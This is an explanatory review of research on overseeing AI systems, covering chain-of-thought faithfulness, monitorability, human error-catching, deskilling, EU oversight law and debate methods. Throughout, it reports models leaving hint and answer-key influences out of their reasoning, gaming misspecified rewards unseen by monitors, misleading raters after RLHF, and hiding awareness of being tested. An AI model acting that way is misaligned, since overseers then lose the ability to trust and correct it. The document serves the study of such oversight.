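| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

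The models' reasoning was most likely to mention the hints that look most like cheating, which helps anyone searching it for misconduct. It was least likely to mention social pressure. An operator applies this pressure whenever she tells a system what she thinks, and she may never see that it influenced the answer.

Models can also switch answers by chance, so the hints may not have caused some of the unacknowledged switches. The sixth hint, which only moved the target to the top of the list of options, gives a rough idea of how often this happens. With that hint, models switched 186 times in about 6,000 runs. With the hint about an earlier conversation, they made about 420 switches that they did not acknowledge, so chance probably explains less than half of those.

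The percentages also depend heavily on how they are measured. Young's second method searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three AI judges. It gave 82.6% overall, and 98.9% instead of 68.3% for one model, Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study but 39% in Anthropic's, and Young attributes the higher score to more explicit hints, a looser standard and possible updates to the model. Because the results vary this much, the tests can't establish how honest a model is in general, but they do show that models quite often leave out a decisive influence. An operator should therefore conclude little when the reasoning doesn't mention one.

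People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a simple keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Developers often keep the raw chain of thought private, so many operators can read only the final answer.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers insert a fragment into a model's reasoning. The fragment is an instruction to leave out something a good answer would include, such as Einstein's name, with either a mild reason (pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name) or an outrageous one (the model hates humans). The fragments changed the outputs, and the models did not disclose this. Written reasoning can therefore drive an answer even when the model's later explanation is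 misleading.

All of the models in Young's study are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Most of the evidence about the best models comes from their developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews that evidence. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its automated audits, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind does not report on faithfulness systematically. The companies define and measure faithfulness differently, so nobody can use these reports to rank their models.

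A study from outside the companies reached a more favourable result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 frontier models and found that a model's explanations help people predict how it will behave. An explanation can leave out one influence and still be informative about others.

### Steps that do no work

A chain of thought can also include steps that contributed nothing to the answer. To find them, researchers interrupt the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer immediately. If it gives the same answer as it does after finishing, the remaining text did not produce that answer.

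Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, did this after every step and then trained two small models to mark their current answer whenever it changed. On competition maths, the models rarely changed an answer once they were confident in it. When the researchers made them continue past the point where they would have stopped, one model never changed its answer and the other did so 16% of the time. The text after that point may still be a useful check, but a reader who wants to know how the model reached its answer can skip most of it.

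The markers make long reasoning easier to oversee because a reader can go straight to the few places where the answer changed. In a game where an agent must avoid hazards such as lava, a simple program read each marked action and, when the final choice was unsafe, substituted the most recent safe one. This raised the success rate from 46% to 96%. The training did not make either model worse at its tasks, though both models were very small by current standards.

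It is harder to detect the opposite case, in which a model needs to write the text to do the computation but the words describe something else. Davies and Bearman describe a test for one version of this, in which researchers reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then does worse, the original wording carried information that an ordinary reader could not see. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports no evidence that the model hides reasoning in this way.

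### Reasoning that people can follow

Training a model only to be correct can make its reasoning harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, showed this on school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. People judging solutions in a limited time made nearly twice as many errors when the solutions came from a model heavily trained for correctness as when they came from a less trained one.

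The researchers' remedy is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a much weaker one, the verifier, which predicts whether a solution is correct. The prover earns a reward when the verifier accepts a correct solution in its helpful role, or a wrong one in its sneaky role. The verifier then trains on both kinds of solution, and the game repeats.

Over several rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no person had taken part in the training. Writing for a weak but suspicious reader evidently helps human readers too. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained for correctness alone, and people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. A developer would release only the helpful version, but the sneaky prover's results show that people can find a solution easy to read and still miss its mistake.

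Since then, the reasoning of some models has drifted away from ordinary language. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found frontier models using English words such as "overshadow" and "illusions" in ways that make no sense to a normal reader. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI reported on a recent case of misbehaving agents, it printed plain-language interpretations next to the agents' original reasoning. Readers who can't follow the original have to trust the interpretation.

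To track this drift, Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would assign the scores, but researchers would first have to calibrate it against human ratings, because a model may well understand text that people can't. Google DeepMind already reports a score of this kind and describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as legible. But the score measures only readability, so the unfaithful calculation of 17 × 24 would get a 4.

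### Which training pressures help and which harm

Researchers often group these properties under the name monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

An ordinary flaw in training can make a model's reasoning reveal less about how it reached its answer. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models with rewards that contradicted their instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. In another task, training rewarded programs that passed some tests and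 failed others. Across all the tasks, an AI monitor that read the reasoning detected only 18% of the cases where a model followed the flawed reward.

Nobody had trained these models to conceal anything. The reward depended only on the output, so training changed the output without removing discussion of the prompt from the reasoning. Flawed rewards are common because developers can't check every property they care about.

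Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing the flaw. A language model compares outputs that earned different rewards and guesses what the reward favours, and the researchers add this guess to the prompt during training. The models began to write things like "We need to produce buggy solution", and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Some of this gain may come from models repeating the prompt, and they might repeat a wrong guess too.

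Penalising a model for particular thoughts is riskier. Davies and Bearman warn that it can train the model to stop writing those thoughts down while the behaviour continues.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. A developer can get the same ability with better monitorability by replacing a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer, but this uses more computing power. Guan and colleagues also improved monitoring by asking the model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the model's reasoning behind its replies. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability itself a training objective.

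The strongest models now need to write out less of their reasoning, and a person can't check steps that were never written. OpenAI said that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can do without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

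Changes in design could make written reasoning uninformative sooner. According to press reports, GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" model, which runs its data through the same layers several times before it writes the next word and so does more of its thinking between words. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have proposed that developers report the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. These reports could warn outsiders before the written reasoning became uninformative.

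AI laboratories have promised little about keeping their models' reasoning monitorable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from several laboratories, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI calls preserving it "a core goal" of its research, but released GPT-6 Astra while reporting that the model's monitorability had fallen. Google DeepMind says that it may show outside evaluators raw chains of thought if this is proportionate to what they need to establish. Davies and Bearman's audit found that all three leading developers fully disclosed how much reading the reasoning improves monitoring, but only partly disclosed how faithful and legible the reasoning is. These disclosures are voluntary and rest mostly on private tests. They would show outsiders a decline in monitorability, but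 do not commit any developer to stop it.

### Translating internal activity into text

If a model doesn't write its reasoning down, researchers can try to read its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each word.

One tool, the Jacobian lens, lists the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. Averaging many of these tables gives a fixed way to convert activity in a middle layer into words. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Nile reaches the sea might represent "Egypt" before it writes "Cairo", and a good lens would show this. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar patterns of activity, computes a separate table for each group and largely discards the groups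 that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed intermediate results like "Egypt" more reliably than the original.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produce whole descriptions instead of single concepts. They train two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to recreate the activation's numbers from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out something important tends to score badly.

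This training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies could come to give a phrase a meaning that only they share, and the training does not penalize false details that leave the reconstruction intact. Even so, in tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

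Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. His team has also shifted its main effort from seeking a complete account of how models work to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months.

Even an accurate description would not establish why a model gave its answer. In the multiplication example, it might show that the model's activations represented the user's suggestion of 408 before the calculation began. But they would represent the suggestion even if it had no effect on the answer. To find out whether it had an effect, researchers have to remove the suggestion from the prompt or the activations and see whether the answer changes.

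## How well do people catch errors in AI work, and does the skill last?

An operator who reviews an agent's finished work usually has a few minutes to check its answer and a log of its steps. She can't rerun the model with part of the prompt removed to see what influenced it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors in roughly these conditions. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with AI agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web on a user's behalf.

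### What people missed when they checked a web agent

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could see the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and a live view of the browser, and could step in at any time. Even so, the person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium passes in ten of twelve.

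The errors were small but changed the result. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

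Participants found the log long and repetitive, so the second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks. These were a flowchart of the agent's actions, a written answer with links to evidence, and a specification, which listed what had to be true for the answer to be right and what the agent had assumed.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
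|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Answer with linked evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, so harder questions may explain some of these differences. People's reasons for accepting wrong answers are more informative. They most often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows which steps the agent took but not whether it did them properly. For example, an agent might sensibly look up reviews of six hiking trails but give a wrong answer because it misread one of them.

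For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and a link to the relevant evidence. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

| | Original display | Redesigned display |
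|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that both came from people no longer rejecting right answers by mistake. People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the redesign saved time but did not help them detect errors.

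The redesign also made people's confidence less useful. With the original display, people were clearly less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a team could have sent the doubtful cases to a second reviewer. With the redesign, this difference disappeared, though the estimate is rough because it rests on 11 wrong acceptances per display. A plausible cause is that the green ticks reassured people, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent falsely reported as met got a green tick.

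These participants caught about half of the errors, but people may catch fewer in everyday work. The participants knew their job was to judge the answers, and many repeated the task themselves in the browser. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in daily life, especially when little was at stake.

### Training a model to win approval

If developers train a model on people's ratings, the model may learn to exploit the raters' weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. During training, automatic scores stood in for human approval. For example, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study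 had checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

Afterwards, 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after the training. They had three minutes for an answer about a passage and ten for a program. They approved more of the outputs from after the training, but correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both times, the share of wrong answers about passages that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one scoring model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

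The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the code was tangled and hard to read, and it passed the evaluators' tests while failing others. On the reading questions, the model supported wrong answers with invented statistics that people found convincing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later examined the training code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that it cut each passage to less than a tenth of its typical length, which in about 87% of cases left too little information to answer the question. The scoring models were not given the passage at all. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the scoring models could not tell whether its answers were correct, so it could only learn to sound right.

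The reviewers then repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer raised its score at the expense of correctness. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often have too little time to check a long text. That is true of many evaluators, but the paper did not mention it, and a developer would normally avoid training a model on questions it cannot answer.

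Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the human trials. The programming experiment also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but this flaw is less severe, and the result may partly hold. The false acceptance rates are still good evidence that people given a few minutes will approve many wrong answers if the case for them is persuasive, but only weak evidence that ordinary training produces such answers.

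The reviewers themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related result, though not a replication. Training a model on feedback raised the share of its responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression).

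### Why monitoring is hard

Researchers studying industrial automation predicted many of these failures long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about people who supervise automatic control systems, for example in process plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave people with the tasks the designers couldn't automate. Usually those tasks are watching the system and taking over when it fails.

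Both jobs are harder than they sound. An operator who rarely controls a plant by hand gets worse at it, but she has to take over when something has gone wrong and the work takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

She also pointed out that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, the person cannot follow the decision as it happens and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. The people who accepted the web agent's answers because its process looked reasonable were doing much the same thing.

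Attention also limits how many errors people catch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and to report an occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. An operator who approves an agent's actions has a similar job. If she reviews 200 actions a day and one in a thousand is wrong, she will encounter about one error a week. A better agent makes fewer errors, but she is more likely to miss each one.

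Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information. It leads people to overlook problems because the system gave no warning (omission errors) and to follow wrong recommendations even though other information contradicts them (commission errors). Practice does not remove the bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found both kinds of error among professional pilots in a flight simulator.

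They also found that telling the pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no clear difference. However, pilots who personally felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This alone doesn't prove that feeling accountable helps, because conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more carefully. A later experiment by the same group (2000) provides stronger evidence. The researchers told randomly chosen students that they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer automation errors.

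Having to explain their decisions therefore gives reviewers a reason to look for evidence, but they have a reason to skip it if their manager counts how many reports they clear. A bonus may be a poor substitute for accountability, since it did not reduce over-reliance among DeepMind's fact-checkers. Accountability can only make people look harder, so it would not have helped Wen's evaluators much on the reading questions, where they already used all their time.

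### Learning less when AI does the work

Checking requires skills that people normally acquire by doing the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help interferes with acquiring them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on understanding the library, reading its code and finding faults.

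The programmers with AI scored about 4 points lower on a 27-point quiz. (The paper calls this a 17% difference, though 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%.) They were not significantly faster on average, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. All of them finished, whereas four of the 26 without AI ran out of time. The largest gap was on questions about finding faults, which is the skill a reviewer of AI code needs most. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

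Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in quite different ways:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
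| Started by asking questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly find and fix faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The last group was the slowest and did worst on the quiz. But these groups are tiny, and their members chose how to work, so curious or able programmers may have picked the better methods. The random assignment supports only the overall comparison between having the assistant and not having it. The study also measured only what people learned about one library within about an hour, not whether experienced programmers lose existing skills or whether the group with AI would have caught up in the following weeks.

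Even brief help from AI can affect how people work after it ends. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people on fractions and reading comprehension. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant, then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the last three problems without it and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%.

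That gap was probably inflated, because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. The second experiment measured everyone's ability beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% for people who had used AI against 77% for those who hadn't, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as people without AI.

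The help lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, so these people can't have forgotten how to do fractions. They had practised less, and they may have got used to not trying. Their pay also didn't depend on getting the answers right, which makes giving up easier than it would be at work. The experiments are good evidence of an immediate drop after help ends, but they don't show whether the drop grows over months of use or disappears after an hour of practice.

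Long-term effects are hard to isolate. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an attempt to use existing data on students, who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. The researchers could not attribute the gap to AI, because exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes.

### Do experts lose skills they already have?

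The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced AI. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

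If AI caused the fall, it is serious, since finding fewer adenomas means preventing fewer cancers. But nobody assigned AI use at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, for example because doctors used AI for some kinds of patient and not others. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for some differences, but they could adjust only for what the hospitals recorded.

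A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
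|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results without AI had clearly changed. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after using AI than before, five did better and two stayed about the same. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were an estimated 7% lower afterwards, with a margin of error from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate was a 31% drop, which is outside that range, but the two margins of error overlap.

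Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Doctors who expect a box to appear around each polyp may search less actively when there is no box, then recover the habit once they stop using AI altogether. This would be reassuring about the doctors' underlying skill but not about sudden failures, because an operator whose AI has just failed is, like the Polish doctors, still used to having it.

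In the Norwegian trial, the inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, and the improvement they would normally have made in that time could hide some harm from AI. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI.

AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained conventionally. The evidence comes from past records of only six doctors. The idea is still plausible, because a system that marks a polyp while the trainee is looking shows her what to look for, whereas the assistant in the Trio experiment could do the whole task.

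### Testing whether people can manage without AI

Organisations can test their own staff before this research is settled. Plans for AI failures often assume that people will switch to manual control, even though no one has tried it recently. One proposal would require an organisation that depends on AI, such as a chemical plant, to show that its staff can run it safely for 72 hours without AI.

Suppose a plant uses AI to choose the settings of a distillation column and to sort its alarms. For the drill, managers switch off both functions and leave the separate emergency shutdown system on. They measure how long the staff take to stabilize the column by hand, perhaps with a target of 30 minutes, and how many mistakes they make. Managers may find that the newer operators have never run the column without AI, or that nobody can find the urgent alarms in the unsorted list. Procedures should also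 state which signs of trouble require switching the AI off and who may do it without asking permission. When the AI is switched back on, it only gives advice at first, and staff compare its advice with their own decisions.

A drill of this kind measures what people can do, which can't be learned from reading a policy. But people who know about the drill will prepare for it, and a real failure may come at night with half the staff. Drills also take up production time. Most importantly, running a plant without AI is a different skill from noticing that the AI is wrong. The drug-trial group could test whether the pharmacologist can work without AI by having her set the dose for an old drug, but to test whether she notices AI errors, they would have to give her an AI proposal with a known error in it.

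If AI takes over work that no team of people could do in the time available, such as rerouting a whole power grid within seconds, staff will always fail a test of doing it by hand. The organisation would then need a simpler, slower way of operating that people can manage, and it should test staff on that instead.

### What the law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many that employers use in hiring and banks use to assess credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override it and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least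 two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act originally scheduled Article 14 to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

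In a 2022 paper on governments' use of algorithms, the policy researcher Ben Green argued that rules of this kind require people to provide oversight that the evidence suggests they mostly can't. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises his further point that such rules make flawed algorithms look legitimate and shield the agencies and vendors responsible for them. It also cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls the human overseer a "moral crumple zone". The overseer takes the blame for a failure she may have had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

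Green proposed putting the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works.

Article 14 allows for human weakness by requiring providers to build systems that people can oversee, which answers part of Green's objection. It also requires people to be aware of automation bias, but that is a much weaker answer, because DeepMind's fact-checkers over-relied on the AI even though the screen warned them that it could be wrong.

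Another reply is that a person who can't find subtle errors may still stop an obvious malfunction. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that this can be important for safety, but they class it as the most limited of three forms of involvement, which they illustrate with a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the driver can only accept or reject the suggested route. In endpoint action, the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the driver starts by saying she wants to visit her sibling. The planner then asks questions, such as when she needs to arrive and what she needs to bring, and may end up suggesting a train.

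They argue that involved interaction has the most potential for safety, because people can correct problems before the system reaches a result, and that laws should distinguish between these forms. Operator-looping would usually count as involved interaction. Their argument is theoretical, though, and more involvement helps only if people's contributions are good. It also makes legal responsibility harder to determine, because the person and the system have shaped the decision together over many exchanges.

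Others defend human involvement for how it changes people's behavior. Chiodo and colleagues describe a proposal by Salloch and Eriksen that doctors and patients should reason together about whether to use an AI system and how to interpret its results. A doctor who has to justify to her patient why she is relying on the AI may be less inclined to accept its output automatically. The experiments on accountability give this some support, though they tested people who had to justify their own performance to researchers, not doctors talking to patients.

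These replies don't remove the need for the evidence Green asked for. A hospital could appoint a trained overseer, give her a stop button and explain automation bias to her, and she might still miss half of the system's errors. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so a regulator could reasonably ask the provider how many errors typical overseers catch in a realistic test.

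## What methods could let a weak judge check a stronger reasoner?

The people who reviewed the web agent's work had to judge whole answers, and they accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. Theorists have looked for ways to give the judge less to check. Some methods split a question into pieces that a person can handle. Others have a second AI look for mistakes, so that the judge only has to examine the point in dispute.

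### Splitting a question into small pieces

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a model on questions that no person can answer or judge directly. Suppose someone has to find the largest risks in a hundred-page design. She asks narrower questions about it, copies of the model answer them, and she combines their answers without having to read the whole design. The model then learns to give her combined answer in one step, and the improved model answers the narrower questions in the next round.

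At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions that the person can answer alone. Once it has learned to answer those, the person and copies of the model can work together on slightly harder questions, and the model learns to answer those too. If every question splits into ten, six levels of splitting produce a million small questions, but nobody has to combine more than ten answers at a time. In effect, the model learns to imitate a huge organisation in which each person does a small job.

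Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a program did the splitting, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can split real tasks.

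Ought (2018), a research organisation, studied that question with human participants. In its relay experiment, each person worked on a programming problem for ten minutes and then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* reports that the groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant sometimes spent a whole turn reading a ten-page document. Participants made the most progress when someone before them had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Bugs were harder to pass on, because finding one often required understanding both the problem and the code. The organisers could not tell whether to blame the method, the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

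Ought (2020) then ran a stricter test with film reviews. An expert read a review, made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, and supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the tree and estimated how likely it was to hold. If any step looked weak, the method rejected the whole claim.

With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. That made it right on 34 of the 49 claims, compared with 25 for rejecting every claim. But Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, and another plausible choice got only 27 right. Judges who saw the same step disagreed widely.

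The splitting failed when the meaning depended on the review as a whole. For example, quotations that called a film's activists "kids" and "brats" seemed to support the false claim that the film followed a group of high-school activists. Remarks throughout the review suggested that they were older, but no short quotation was enough to correct the impression. Judges also overlooked missing evidence. Under one setting, they accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases they had not noticed that part of the claim had no support. The second expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review and no quotation can show that something is absent.

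Ought hoped deeper trees would help. They would make each step simpler but add more steps, and one misjudged step is enough to reject a true claim.

### How a debate narrows a disagreement

In amplification, the person has to decide how to split the question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) leaves that to two competing AI systems. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge chooses the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

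Suppose the two systems, Alice and Bob, are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had thought of neither point, but she can check the last one. The debate never lists everything about Alaska and Bali, because each side attacks the weakest point in the other's case.

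Two debaters can quickly find the disputed step in a calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers up to 1,048,576. The true number is 82,025, but confirming it means testing about a million numbers. The judge instead asks Alice for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. She might give the correct 43,390 for the lower half and 38,636 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob, the other debater, disputes the upper count, and Alice has to split it in the same way. After 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

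A computation of a billion steps needs only ten more splits. The method also works for a simulation. Alice states the result at the halfway point, and Bob chooses the half that he thinks contains an error.

Irving and colleagues express this power in terms of complexity classes. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. They prove that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a judge limited to polynomial time (the limit that defines P) who reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. A judge with the same limit who checks one system's answers without a debate can handle only problems in NP. PSPACE contains all of NP and probably much more, including perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

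"Optimal play" is a very strong assumption. Both debaters must always make the best possible move, and the theorem assumes they have unlimited computing power to find it. In the example, Bob has to know the correct count for every stretch that Alice splits. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Real debates depend on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say researchers have to test in each setting.

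Irving and colleagues also identify cases where debate could fail. If a simulation involves chance, Alice can choose the random outcomes. She can describe a coin landing heads a thousand times in a row, and Bob cannot point to an impossible step, because any single toss may land heads. The last step of a debate may also be too hard for the judge. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, the judge may have to decide whether one line follows from another without knowing what the words mean. They think a person could sometimes do this from the form of the argument alone, but they expect readers to be uneasy with the idea.

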